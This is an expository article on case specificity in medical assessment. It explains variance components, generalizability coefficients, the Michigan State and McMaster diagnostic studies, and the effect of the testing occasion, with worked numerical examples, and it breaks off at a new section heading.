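# Case specificity: why clinical performance varies more across cases than across clinicians

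## What case specificity is and how score variance is divided

Case specificity is the finding in medical education research that a clinician's performance on one clinical case poorly predicts their performance on another. A case is one clinical problem that an examinee has to handle, presented on paper, by an actor playing a patient or in a chat. John Norcini, a specialist in the assessment of doctors, called case specificity the "one truth in medical education". The finding dates from the 1970s, when researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University observed doctors and students working with simulated patients, and it has since appeared in most kinds of medical examination.

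Two hypothetical residents (doctors in specialist training), Ana and Ben, sit the same examination. Ana recognises within minutes that a man's chest pain is a heart attack, but then mistakes an ordinary case of gout for an infected joint. Ben misses the heart attack but recognises the gout at once. An examiner who watched only one of these cases would put either Ana or Ben well ahead, depending on the case, and would learn little about which of them is the better doctor.

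Case specificity is the claim that what happened with Ana and Ben is routine. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005), a review of three decades of work, put the typical correlation between success on one problem and success on another at 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two problems rank clinicians identically, and a correlation of 0 that the rankings are unrelated. Even at 0.3, scores on one case account for only about 9% of the variance in scores on the other.

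### The finding and its proposed explanations

*How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage, Page and Keane, 2006) states case specificity in its strong form: "success on any case is specific to that case". Someone can accept this as a description of examination results without having a view on why it happens. Authors often use two other terms as synonyms for case specificity, but those terms do imply a cause.

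Content specificity is the explanation that a clinician's performance varies across cases because their knowledge varies across topics. On this account, Ana scores higher on heart attacks than on gout because she has seen many heart attacks and little gout. Gruppen (2016) similarly argues in *Clinical Reasoning* that solving a problem in one discipline does little to predict success on a problem in another, and that performance depends on knowledge, with little contribution from any general reasoning skill. According to Norman, Arthur Elstein of the Michigan State group used "content specificity" to name the finding itself, that performance varies across cases. Readers of papers from the 1980s therefore have to check whether the term means the pattern or the explanation.

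Context specificity attributes differences in performance to circumstances other than the medical content. Konopasky, Artino and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding context specificity*, describe it as a physician reaching different diagnoses for two patients who have the same symptoms, findings and disease. The circumstances they cite involve the physician (lack of sleep), the patient (a rambling history, a challenge to the doctor's credentials) or the setting (an electronic record that does not work).

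If uneven knowledge fully explains case specificity, two cases that draw on the same knowledge should rank clinicians in the same order. If circumstances matter, clinicians should perform differently on the same medical content when the surroundings change. Konopasky and colleagues tested the second prediction with filmed cases and found a large effect for a patient with angina but none for a patient with diabetes, so their data only partly support context specificity.

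Kreiter and Bergus (2007) asked in *Case Specificity* whether case specificity is a real phenomenon or an artifact of measurement. They compared measuring clinical skill with measuring a thumb. Repeated ruler measurements of one thumb vary far less than thumbs vary between people. Repeated measurements of one student's clinical skill, each with a different simulated patient and an examiner's checklist, scatter widely because both the definition of the skill and the instrument are much less precise. Some of what looks like case specificity might be only that scatter. Investigating this further requires dividing up the spread in scores.

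### The model

The standard method is generalizability theory, a statistical technique that splits the variance of scores among several sources and then predicts how reliable other versions of the test would be. Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, includes a simple design in which every person answers every question. With clinicians and cases in those places, the model is:

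score = grand mean + clinician effect + case effect + (clinician-by-case interaction and error)

Suppose the average of all scores in an examination is 60 out of 100. Ana averages 70 over her cases, so her clinician effect is +10. Clinicians average 40 on the gout case, so its case effect is −20. Ana's expected score on gout is therefore 60 + 10 − 20 = 50. If she scores 25, the difference of −25 goes into the last term.

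Each of the three effects has a variance, and the three variances add up to the total. Psychometricians call them variance components.

V(clinician) is the variance between clinicians in the average score each would earn over an unlimited supply of cases. It must be estimated because nobody can observe those averages directly. In an ordinary examination, this is the variance examiners want to measure.

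V(case) is the spread in difficulty. It is large when some cases are much harder than others for everybody.

V(interaction and error), also called the residual, is the remaining variance. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, describes the interaction as the extent to which the relative ordering of persons changes from one task to the next. In a Council of Europe example, John is especially good on items 1 and 2, while Mary does very badly on item 3 and very well on item 17. The error comes from momentary events, such as a lapse of attention, a lucky guess or a marker ticking the wrong box.

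The interaction and the error share a bracket because each clinician in a typical examination meets each case only once. Schauber, Hecht and Nouns, in *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation*, point out that examiners therefore do not know whether a student would get the same score on the same question a second time. If Ana fails the gout case, she may know little about gout, or she may have had a bad ten minutes. Separating these explanations requires repeated attempts or some other extra information. Data from single attempts cannot support the claim that the residual is case specificity.

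### Two meanings of "varies more across cases"

This literature is often summarised as showing that performance varies more across cases than across clinicians. That can mean two things, only one of which is case specificity. The made-up scores below illustrate both.

| | Chest pain | Gout | Rash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases of unequal difficulty** | | | | |
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
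| Ben | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Cara | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| **Clinicians good at different cases** | | | | |
| Ana | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Ben | 50 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Cara | 40 | 30 | 80 | 50 |

In both halves the three clinicians average 70, 60 and 50, and each clinician's scores range over at least 30 points. In the upper half the scores vary this much because the cases differ in difficulty. The rash is hard for everyone and the chest pain is easy for everyone, while Ana leads Ben and Ben leads Cara on every case. V(case) is 400 and V(clinician) is 100, so difficulty produces four times as much variance as the clinicians do. The upper half has no case specificity, and any one of the three cases is enough to rank the clinicians perfectly.

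In the lower half, every case has the same average, 60, so V(case) is zero. But Ana is best on chest pain, Ben on gout and Cara on the rash. Because of this case specificity, their ranking depends entirely on which case the examiner picks.

The lower half also shows why analysts cannot simply read V(clinician) off the spread of the averages. Part of that spread comes from the luck of which cases each clinician drew. The residual variance there is 850, and averaging over three cases leaves a third of it, about 283, in each clinician's average. The averages of 70, 60 and 50 have a variance of only 100, so the estimate of V(clinician) is 100 − 283 = −183. Because variances cannot be negative, analysts usually set such estimates to zero and attribute them to a small sample, and a sample of three clinicians and three cases is certainly small.

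Differences in case difficulty leave the ranking intact only if everyone is tested on the same cases. Suppose, in the upper half, that Ana gets the rash and Cara the chest pain. Cara scores 70 to Ana's 50, although Ana is better on every case. When clinicians get different cases, differences in difficulty add error to the ranking, and the calculations have to count them as error.

The two readings are easy to confuse, and published work has done so. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, analysed a practical examination that 439 fourth-year students in Korea took in 2021. In this format, known as an OSCE, students move through timed stations, most with an actor as the patient, and an examiner fills in a checklist at each. The case component accounted for between 0 and 2% of the variance on each of the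 four days. Park and colleagues treated this as agreement with recent studies in which cases were not the main source of variance, and they discussed it under the heading of case specificity. But a case component near zero means only that the eight cases were about equally hard. The relevant figure for case specificity is the student-by-case component, which was also small, at 1.7 to 2.6%, but larger than the student component on all four days.

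### Shares of variance and what the test is for

An intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from one named source. The name of the source is part of the number. Here is an invented examination, with values that keep the arithmetic simple. Each clinician gets a score between 0 and 1 on each case, and the components are

V(clinician) = 0.02, V(case) = 0.05, V(interaction and error) = 0.13,

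which add up to 0.20. The ICC for clinicians is 0.02/0.20, or 0.10. The ICC for cases is 0.25. The remaining 0.65 is residual. Someone who reported "an ICC of 0.25" from this examination without saying of what would mislead most readers, who would take it for a fact about the clinicians. The same care applies to ICCs for raters. As *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills* notes, an inter-rater coefficient allows for differences between raters and leaves out the effect of cases and of occasions.

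Whether a large share of the variance is desirable depends on the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. In an examination, that is the clinicians, so an examiner would like their share to be large. When physicians instead grade a set of written answers, the object of measurement is the answers, and differences between the physicians are unwanted. The organisers would then want to reduce a 10% share for physicians, even though it is calculated in the same way.

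The choice also determines what counts as error. In a teaching example that Brennan and NCME both use, people write essays on three prompts and two raters mark each essay. The expected reliability is 0.74 if the investigator wants to generalise to other prompts of the same kind. It is 0.88 if only those three prompts matter, because a person's particular strength on a prompt then counts as part of what the test measures. Medical examiners nearly always want to generalise to patients who were not in the examination, so they count the clinician-by-case interaction as error.

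### From one case to a whole examination

The clinicians' 10% share in the invented examination looks hopeless. It describes a single case, however, and no serious examination consists of one. The generalizability coefficient is the expected reliability, from 0 to 1, of a score averaged over a given number of cases:

generalizability coefficient = V(clinician) / [V(clinician) + V(interaction and error) / number of cases]

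The residual is divided by the number of cases because it differs from case to case. Ana's good luck on one case partly cancels her bad luck on another, and luck cancels more completely over more cases. V(clinician) is not divided because whatever makes Ana better on average affects her score on every case. V(case) is left out, which assumes that everyone sits the same cases and that the ranking is what matters.

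With one case the coefficient is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.13), which is 0.13. With ten cases the error falls to 0.013 and the coefficient rises to 0.61. With thirty cases the coefficient is 0.82. The clinicians and the degree of case specificity are the same in all three examinations. Each added case helps less than the one before, so going from one case to ten raises the coefficient more than the next twenty cases do.

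The one-case value, 0.13, is also the expected correlation between clinicians' scores on any two cases in this examination. It falls within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Norman gives, so the correlations in the early studies and the variance components in later ones describe the same thing, and either can be used in the formula. To reach 0.80, the lower end of the range Park and colleagues cite for end-of-course examinations in medical schools, an examination needs 36 cases if the correlation between cases is 0.1, and ten if it is 0.3. In the simple design where everyone takes every case, the coefficient is identical to Cronbach's alpha, which many examination reports already give.

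On the first day of the Korean examination, students accounted for only 1.45% of the variance, but their total scores were still tolerably reliable. The student-by-case component accounted for 2.60% and the residual for 42.58%. Most of the rest was differences in difficulty between checklist items (an item is one scored question or action within a case). These percentages apply to the score on a single item. Each student's total combined 163 items from eight cases, so the error is 2.60/8 + 42.58/163, or about 0.59, and the coefficient is 1.45/(1.45 + 0.59) = 0.71.

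When an examination has a pass mark, V(case) also counts as error. If Ana needs 60 to pass, a hard set of cases can make her fail, even if it lowers Ben's score equally and so doesn't change their ranking. Brennan calls the resulting figure the index of dependability. In the invented examination, it is 0.53 for ten cases and 0.77 for thirty, compared with 0.61 and 0.82 for ranking. The index's lower figures also apply to ranking when each clinician gets a separate random draw of cases.

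These projections assume that the extra cases come from the same pool as the old ones, and that everything else that varies in real life also varied during the examination. The second assumption usually fails. If everyone sits the test on one day, a resident who is ill that day does worse on every case, and the analysis counts the illness as lower ability. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, warn that a coefficient from a single sitting omits the occasion as a source of error and so tends to be too high.

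### Why a small clinician share can mislead

Two features of examinations push the clinicians' share down without any help from uneven knowledge or distracting circumstances.

One source of residual variance is right-or-wrong marking. A score that can only be 0 or 1 has a variance of p(1−p), where p is the proportion of correct answers. That is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.21 when 70% are. Suppose Ana would get a certain kind of case right seven times in ten. On any one case she scores 1 or 0, so her mark differs from her real chance of success by 0.3 or 0.7, and the variance of those differences is 0.21. This is ten times V(clinician) in the invented examination.

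It could account for all of the residual there. If the cases in that examination were marked right or wrong and 72% of the marks were right, the total variance would be 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.20. Subtracting 0.02 for clinicians and 0.05 for cases leaves 0.13, even if each clinician's advantage or disadvantage were the same on every case.

Schauber and colleagues tested this with 5,000 simulated data sets, each with 300 persons and 100 right-or-wrong items. In their model, a single ability governs the chance of success on every item, so nobody had special strengths or weaknesses. The usual analysis still attributed 2.5% of the variance to persons, 25% to items and 72.5% to the residual, a pattern that authors report as case specificity. Schauber and colleagues argue that a residual of 70% may reflect only the probabilistic link between ability and success. With these variance shares, a 100-item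 test still has a generalizability coefficient of about 0.78.

The simulation gives less reason to infer uneven knowledge from a large residual. It does not prove that real clinicians lack uneven strengths, since data from clinicians who have them could look much the same. Whatever causes the residual, an examiner still cannot rank clinicians on one right-or-wrong case. The built-in noise is smaller when a case score averages twenty checklist items than when it is a single right-or-wrong diagnosis, so residuals from the two kinds of scoring are not comparable.

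The other feature is who sits the test. V(clinician) measures how much the examinees differ from one another, so it is small when they are similar. Lee and Harris note that reliability coefficients are sensitive to the make-up of the group tested, but the standard error of measurement is much less so. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a person's observed score and their long-run average.

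If the invented examination were given to a more uniform group, such as final-year students from one school, V(clinician) might drop from 0.02 to 0.005 while the case and residual variances stayed the same. The clinicians' share of the variance would then fall from 10% to under 3%, and the coefficient would fall from 0.61 to 0.28 for ten cases and from 0.82 to 0.54 for thirty. The standard error of a ten-case score would still be the square root of 0.013, about 0.11, so each person's score would be as precise as before. A study of students at one school and a study that mixes students with experienced specialists can therefore report very different clinician shares even when individual performance is equally uneven across cases in both.

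## The Michigan State studies of physicians at work

Around 1970 Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka of Michigan State University set out to learn what good diagnosticians do that other physicians do not. They expected to find a general reasoning skill that good physicians apply to every patient. Medical schools could have taught such a skill directly, and examiners could have tested it with almost any case, since a resident who reasoned well about chest pain would also reason well about gout. Their results, reported in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), gave little support to this expectation and became the starting point for research on case specificity.

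### The belief in a general skill

The idea of a general problem-solving ability came largely from psychology. Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, say research on clinical competence before the 1970s was mainly concerned with this ability. Servant-Miklos (2018), in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, traces the idea to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who began work in 1955 on the premise that the human mind, like a computer, is a general problem-solving device. Newell and Simon asked people to talk their way through a problem, recorded what they said, and wrote programs that went through the same steps in the same order. They were looking for steps that stay the same whatever the problem is about. According to Servant-Miklos, Elstein and Shulman brought these methods into medicine.

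According to Gordon's Michigan State dissertation, *Heuristic Training for Diagnostic Problem Solving Among Advanced Medical Students*, medical schools typically assumed that better diagnosis comes from gathering the facts thoroughly and impartially before interpreting them. A student can follow this general method without knowing anything about the disease in question.

The neurologist Howard Barrows, who ran a parallel programme at McMaster University, had worked briefly with Shulman and Elstein in 1969, when both groups wanted to use simulated patients to study how physicians think. In their book on problem-based learning, Barrows and Tamblyn (1980) went further than most, arguing that schools could and should teach clinical reasoning by giving students unfamiliar problems. They wanted assessors to look at how students observe, form hypotheses and decide what to ask. They also thought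 that precise knowledge could do harm by fixing students' attention on whatever they had just learned.

### How the studies worked

The Michigan State programme mainly compared physicians whom colleagues had named as excellent diagnosticians with physicians without that reputation. Servant-Miklos describes this as a comparison of experts with novices, whereas Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues, in *LCS*, a study of diagnosis in children's heart disease, write of expert and less expert physicians. The difference matters because comparing doctors with students mostly reveals the effects of medical training, and Elstein's group wanted to know what distinguishes the best diagnosticians among people who all have that training. Norman, who reviews the Michigan State and McMaster work together, includes students at various levels among the people observed.

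Actors played the patients, each learning one history and set of findings. Every physician therefore saw the same cases, which rarely happens in practice. The physician took the history, asked for examination findings and test results, and gave a diagnosis.

Norman reports that the Michigan State researchers recorded physicians' reasoning by having them think aloud as they worked, while the McMaster researchers used stimulated recall, in which a physician watches a videotape of the encounter and explains what he or she was thinking at each point. Beck's *Teaching clinical problem-solving strategies to medical students* (1985) lists stimulated recall among the Michigan State methods too.

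The physicians also worked on written problems. The common paper format of the period was the patient management problem, in which the examinee reads a short opening, chooses questions, examinations and tests from lists, and uncovers the result of each choice. Written problems cost less than hiring actors and leave an exact record of what the examinee asked for, but the lists can remind physicians of questions they would not have thought of alone.

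Besides the accuracy of the diagnosis, the researchers scored how physicians reached it. They noted how much of the case a physician had heard before forming a first hypothesis and how many hypotheses the physician considered at once. They also scored thoroughness, meaning how many of the available findings the physician collected, and accuracy of interpretation, meaning whether the physician read each finding correctly as evidence for or against a hypothesis. Pain that sharpens with every breath, for example, counts against a heart attack. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, point out that some clinicians collect all the findings but misread them, while others collect few and read them correctly.

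### What the physicians did

The physicians formed several diagnostic hypotheses within a few minutes of meeting the patient, before they had gathered all the facts, and spent the rest of the encounter looking for findings that would rule each one in or out. Psychologists call this the hypothetico-deductive method. A physician seeing a man with chest pain, for example, might soon think of a heart attack, a clot in the lung and acid reflux, and then ask about breathlessness, recent surgery and meals.

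People at every level used much the same method, which is why Norman called it "too general" as an account of expertise. Sprafka (1973) had already concluded in her dissertation, *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization on Certain Aspects of Medical Problem Solving*, that it made little difference whether people formed their first hypothesis early or late, or whether they formed many or few. Chess research had similarly found that stronger and weaker players did not differ in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they searched, as the introduction to Feltovich's study notes.

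The differences the studies did find were in medical content. Feltovich and colleagues report that the expert physicians at Michigan State interpreted findings more accurately, and that at McMaster experience was related to which hypotheses physicians considered, but not to how many. Norman adds that the accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. Thoroughness was a poor measure of expertise, which counts against the ideal of collecting every fact.

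Success on one problem was also a weak predictor of success on the next. Norman's range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between problems summarises typical results from this early research and is not a statistic from the 1978 book. Suppose that each diagnosis is either right or wrong, that physicians get 60% of cases right, and that the correlation between any two cases is 0.2. Of the physicians who solve the first case, 68% (60% + 0.2 × 40%) will solve the second, compared with 48% (60% − 0.2 × 60%) of those who fail the first. At a correlation of 0.1 the two figures are 64% and 54%, and at 0.3 they are 72% and 42%.

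Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, calls it a robust finding that solving one problem does not accurately predict solving another, even within one specialty. Sprafka had earlier seen a related pattern in her own data, where the causes of differences in accuracy seemed to vary from problem to problem.

Wimmers and colleagues credit Elstein with the name "case specificity", although in Norman's account his term was "content specificity".

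### From weak correlations to knowledge

Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka concluded that experts differ from weaker problem solvers mainly in what they have stored in memory. Bordage's *Prototypes and semantic qualifiers* quotes the key passage of their book, which attributes the difference more to the "repertory of their experiences" than to planning and problem-solving technique.

Successful and unsuccessful diagnosticians used the same method, so the method cannot explain why some succeeded. A physician who succeeded on one case often failed on another, so whatever produces success must change from case to case, as knowledge does. Experts also scored higher on interpreting findings, which also suggests that knowledge matters, because nobody can judge whether a finding counts against a disease without knowing the disease.

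Servant-Miklos is more critical of the book. In her view, the group would not give up content-free reasoning techniques even after its own results had undercut them, and fell back on the idea that some of them take long training to acquire.

Knowledge is a reasonable explanation of the weak correlations, but these data could not establish it. The most serious gap is that no physician worked through the same case twice, so unstable scores may explain part of the low correlations. Psychometricians have a standard correction for this:

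corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of case A × reliability of case B)

Reliability here is the correlation between the same physicians' scores if they could take the same case twice with no memory of the first attempt. If it is 0.5 for both cases, an observed correlation of 0.2 between the cases becomes 0.4 when corrected for unreliability. If it is 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.8, which means that physicians who are good at one case tend to be good at the other, but noisy scores hide this. The 1978 data are compatible with either reliability.

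The small number of cases weakens the comparison of the two groups. By the formula in the previous section, if the correlation between cases is 0.2, an average over four cases has a generalizability coefficient of only 0.50. A study with a handful of cases therefore measures each physician's overall accuracy poorly, and could easily have missed a real difference between excellent and ordinary physicians. The colleagues who named the excellent physicians had also seen only some of each physician's cases, and if performance varies that much from case to case, a reputation based on a few of them is unreliable. The excellent group may therefore not have been much better than the other one.

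The correlations are also uncertain because the groups of physicians were small. Studies that take people back through videotapes of their own consultations are slow and rarely large. With 25 physicians, an observed correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.55, so a single coefficient from such a group is almost no evidence on its own. The finding is persuasive because low correlations appeared in study after study. The physicians also had fairly similar training, which by itself lowers the correlations.

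### What later work kept and changed

Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka looked back on the project in *Medical Problem Solving: A Ten-Year Retrospective* (1990), and Elstein later revised the account further with Schwarz. Elstein and Schwarz keep the main conclusion, that accuracy depends less on strategy than on mastery of content. They still hold that experienced physicians form hypotheses quickly, and that these are better than a novice's, but they give up the claim that everyone reasons in the same way. On familiar problems, they write, experts often recognise the disease without explicitly testing hypotheses, either because the patient resembles one they remember or because the findings fit a general picture of it. Experienced physicians probably save the hypothetico-deductive method for difficult cases.

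There had been a sign of this at Michigan State, where Allal concluded in a dissertation that direct retrieval from memory, more than any guided search, seemed to be the main way physicians formulate a problem.

The revision makes case specificity easier to understand. Elstein and Schwarz argue that whether a case is easy or hard depends on the particular clinician's knowledge and experience, so one physician may recognise a heart attack at once but have to work hard to diagnose a swollen joint. The revision also casts some doubt on the finding that everybody used the same method. Eva notes that people are often unaware of where their decisions come from. A physician who had recognised the disease immediately might still, when asked to think aloud, have described an orderly process of testing hypotheses.

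Teaching changed more slowly than theory. Between 1977 and 1984, partly under Barrows's influence, McMaster introduced a curriculum centred on solving patients' problems. According to Servant-Miklos, the school abandoned it in 1993, after many of its students failed the national medical examination, and gave more room to content. One school's failure rate can have many causes, so this is weak evidence about reasoning skills. Elstein and Schwarz still defend problem-based learning, but now on the grounds that it helps students organise their knowledge in a form they can use with patients.

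Beck's experiment shows how hard it is to teach a strategy that works on every case. He randomly assigned 35 preclinical students to one of two versions of the same material on congenital heart disease. One version grouped diseases that are easy to confuse, and its readers also heard a short lecture on general reasoning strategies. The other, given to the control group, was laid out like an ordinary textbook. A few days later all the students diagnosed three simulated patients. The groups did equally well on the textbook-like case. More of the specially taught students solved the unusual case, but more of the control students solved the moderately difficult one. Even the benefit of instruction depended on the case, although with so few students some of the pattern may be chance.

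Feltovich and colleagues had studied physicians' knowledge, which they thought the 1978 research had neglected. They gave four cases of congenital heart disease to twelve people: four students who had each looked after 25 to 30 such patients, four trainees with about 150, and four experts with 400 to several thousand. Some of the cases were misleading at first. In one, the heart sounds were typical of a common defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, but the child had a rarer disease that produces the same sounds. To diagnose it, a physician had to know that the rarer disease existed, that it produces those sounds, and which later findings ruled out the common defect. Performance differed consistently with experience, and the researchers traced the errors of the less experienced to gaps in this kind of knowledge.

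That is closer to direct evidence for the knowledge explanation than anything in the 1978 book, but it still compares people who differ in many ways at once. Norman warns that experts probably know more than novices about everything in their field, so having more of one kind of knowledge does not prove that this kind makes them accurate. A stricter test would check whether performance still varies across cases that require the same knowledge. Norman, Tugwell and colleagues examined that question in 1985 with residents, students and simulated patients, in *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving*.

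## Experiments that kept the diagnosis the same

In a 1985 experiment, Norman and colleagues gave residents and clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards) a series of simulated patients and systematically varied the medical content. The series included the same problem presented twice, with a different actor playing the patient each time. Everyone also took a multiple-choice test on the patients' diagnoses.

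If the knowledge explanation is right, Ana misses gout because she knows little about it. She should then miss it again when another actor comes in with the same swollen joint, and also get the written questions about gout wrong.

The results supported neither prediction. Of the four scores from the encounters, three correlated only weakly between two presentations of the same problem, and none correlated with scores on the multiple-choice test.

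### A kappa of 0.12

The residents' diagnostic accuracy on the two presentations agreed with a kappa of 0.12. Kappa measures agreement after discounting the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that 60% of residents get the diagnosis right each time. If the first result had no bearing on the second, 36% would be right twice and 16% wrong twice, so 52% would get the same result both times by chance. A kappa of 0.12 would put agreement 12% of the way from 52% to 100%, or at about 58%. The other 42% would solve the case once and miss it once.

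Raw agreement percentages can mislead. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, pairs of doctors who read the same written case gave the same diagnosis 54.9% of the time, slightly less than the 58% in the example. But they would have agreed only 13.1% of the time by chance, because they had many diagnoses to choose from. Their chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa) was therefore 0.48, four times the figure for the residents.

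Kappa equals the ordinary correlation between two results when the proportion of correct answers is the same on both occasions. In that case, the kappa of 0.12 can be compared with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier researchers had found between different problems. Success with one patient predicted success with another patient who had the same disease about as poorly as it usually does when the diseases differ.

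### What is left of the knowledge explanation

A resident's knowledge of a disease does not change between one simulated patient and the next, so something else must have changed the results. It could also explain much of the variation between different problems. Uneven knowledge may still contribute, but low correlations between cases are no longer evidence for it, since they also appear when the cases require identical knowledge.

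A resident may plausibly know about a disease and still fail to think of it, which fits the Michigan State finding that the accuracy of the early hypotheses matters so much. Defenders of the knowledge explanation could make this point, but they would be giving up their claim that differences in knowledge explain the variation. If Ana knows enough about gout and thinks of it on one occasion but not on the other, her knowledge of gout is not what varies.

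The lack of any relationship with the multiple-choice test is weaker evidence than it first appears, because unreliable scores limit the correlation that two measures can show, as the correction in the previous section implies. If the reliability of the diagnosis score is 0.12 and that of the written test is 0.70 (an assumed value, and a generous one for a few questions per disease), the limit is √(0.12 × 0.70), or 0.29. Even if knowledge completely determined how often each resident would solve such a case in the long run, the expected correlation would be no higher than this, and a study of a few dozen people could easily miss it. The written test also covers only what people can recognise in a list of answers.

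The conclusion from this experiment therefore depends mostly on the poor agreement between repeats, which could also be because the scores were mostly noise.

### The occasion hidden in the residual

Kreiter and Bergus argued for this explanation in 2007. They observed that cognitive psychologists had built theories of how clinicians reason from what educators treat as measurement error. When each clinician is observed only once on each case, the analysis cannot separate a lasting weakness from a bad day. It leaves out the occasion, the particular time at which the clinician took the case, so any variation due to the occasion is counted as coming from another source.

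Adding the occasion to the model from the first section shows where that variation goes:

score = grand mean + clinician + case + occasion + clinician-by-case + clinician-by-occasion + case-by-occasion + (clinician-by-case-by-occasion and error)

The terms that involve the clinician matter most. If Ana is weak on gout whenever she meets it, the variation is clinician-by-case. If she slept badly on Tuesday and did worse on every patient, it is clinician-by-occasion. If she missed gout on Tuesday because the actor described the pain vaguely and she thought of infection first, but would have recognised it on Thursday, it belongs to the last term.

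When everybody sits each case once, on one day, the seven sources collapse into three. The variance that the examiners report for clinicians is then

V(clinician) + V(clinician-by-occasion),

and the variance that they report as residual is

V(clinician-by-case) + V(clinician-by-case-by-occasion and error).

Calling the residual "case specificity", in the sense of lasting strengths and weaknesses, means assuming that the second half of that sum is small. The invented examination from the first section, with 0.02 for clinicians and 0.13 for the residual, is consistent with that assumption being true or false. To keep the arithmetic short, the table omits any effect of clinicians having generally good or bad days.

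| | Lasting strengths and weaknesses | Momentary ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| V(clinician) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| V(clinician-by-case) | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| V(clinician-by-case-by-occasion and error) | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Residual in a single sitting | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Correlation between two different cases | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Correlation between two attempts at the same case | 0.87 | 0.20 |

An examination board that sees only one sitting gets identical results in both columns, but the bottom row distinguishes them. A clinician's two attempts at the same case share the clinician effect and the clinician-by-case effect, so their expected correlation is (0.02 + 0.11)/0.15 in the first column and (0.02 + 0.01)/0.15 in the second. Attempts at two different cases share only the clinician effect, so their expected correlation is 0.02/0.15 in both columns. Subtracting this from the same-case correlation gives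 the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between clinicians in which cases they handle well, which is 0.73 in the first column and 0.07 in the second.

The 1985 experiment looks much more like the second column. Its same-case figure of 0.12 is at the bottom of the usual range for different cases, which leaves almost no variance for the clinician-by-case interaction. This counts against the knowledge explanation and any other theory in which clinicians have stable profiles of strong and weak cases, so Kreiter and Bergus can cite the experiment as support.

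Their argument shows only that the residual from a single sitting is ambiguous. That residual might still consist largely of real differences in knowledge. Measuring that share requires repeated observations, which are rare in every field that uses such scores. For example, the physician graders for HealthBench, a later test of medical language models, did not supply repeat gradings.

Which column is correct matters more to psychologists studying how physicians think than to boards that only want to rank physicians fairly, because the boards have to deal with a noisy score either way. In a 2008 comment that Schauber and colleagues quote, Kreiter concluded that scores which fail to generalise indicate poor measurement and may call for better methods.

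### School pupils who repeated their science tests

Researchers on school science had already encountered the same ambiguity and partly resolved it. They were studying performance assessments, in which a pupil carries out a practical investigation and a trained rater scores it. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) reported on 186 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils who each did three such tasks. The pupils measured how much water different paper towels absorb, worked out the electrical contents of sealed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry surroundings, and light or dark ones.

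Pupils' performance varied a great deal from one task to another, and Shavelson and colleagues attributed most of the measurement error to the choice of tasks. This is the same pattern as case specificity, here in children doing experiments with sow bugs. Poor marking is unlikely to explain it. In *On the Assessment of Science Achievement*, Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (1998) concluded from research on raters that people can learn to score complex performances reliably if someone keeps checking them.

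In 1997 Lee Cronbach, who had developed generalizability theory, and three colleagues objected that pupils normally do each task on a single occasion, so a large pupil-by-task component may contain a large pupil-by-task-by-occasion component. Kreiter and Bergus later raised the same objection in medicine. Testing this was expensive because the same pupils had to repeat the same tasks, and Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo knew of perhaps one study of practical science tests that had done it. That study, *On the Stability of Performance Assessments* (Ruiz-Primo, Baxter and Shavelson, 1993), had 29 sixth-graders complete three investigations twice, five months apart.

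Shavelson, Ruiz-Primo and Wiley (1999), in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, then re-analysed their data to test this objection and found that Cronbach's group was partly right. The large variation between tasks came both from some pupils being better at some tasks than at others and from the same pupil doing better or worse on the same task from one occasion to the next. School science therefore lay between the two columns of the table above.

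This mattered for test design. Shavelson's group had earlier recommended using many tasks, grouping similar tasks before sampling from each group, or both. Grouping is an easy way to deal with pupils who are strong on electricity and weak on living things, because it guarantees that everyone gets some of each. It doesn't help with a pupil who solves the electrical boxes in October and fails the same boxes in March.

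The re-analysis also changed a conclusion about test formats. The group had previously held that watching a pupil work and marking the pupil's notebook were interchangeable methods, but a computer simulation was not. After taking the occasion into account, they found all three equally interchangeable, though only up to a limit set by how much each pupil's performance varied. That variation at least partly explained why the simulation had seemed different.

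Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue (2000) found something similar with eighth-graders who took two tests on electric circuits, one with real equipment and one on paper, and took both again about a month later. Including the testing occasion in the model changed which sources of error looked substantial and lowered the estimated dependability of the scores.

These results apply only partly to medicine. Children who are still learning a subject may change a lot in five months, and if some learn faster than others, real learning will appear as an occasion effect. A physician's grasp of chest pain should be steadier. The results are still relevant because they show that a component researchers had attributed to tasks could include a sizeable contribution from the occasion.

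### General practitioners who saw the same patient twice

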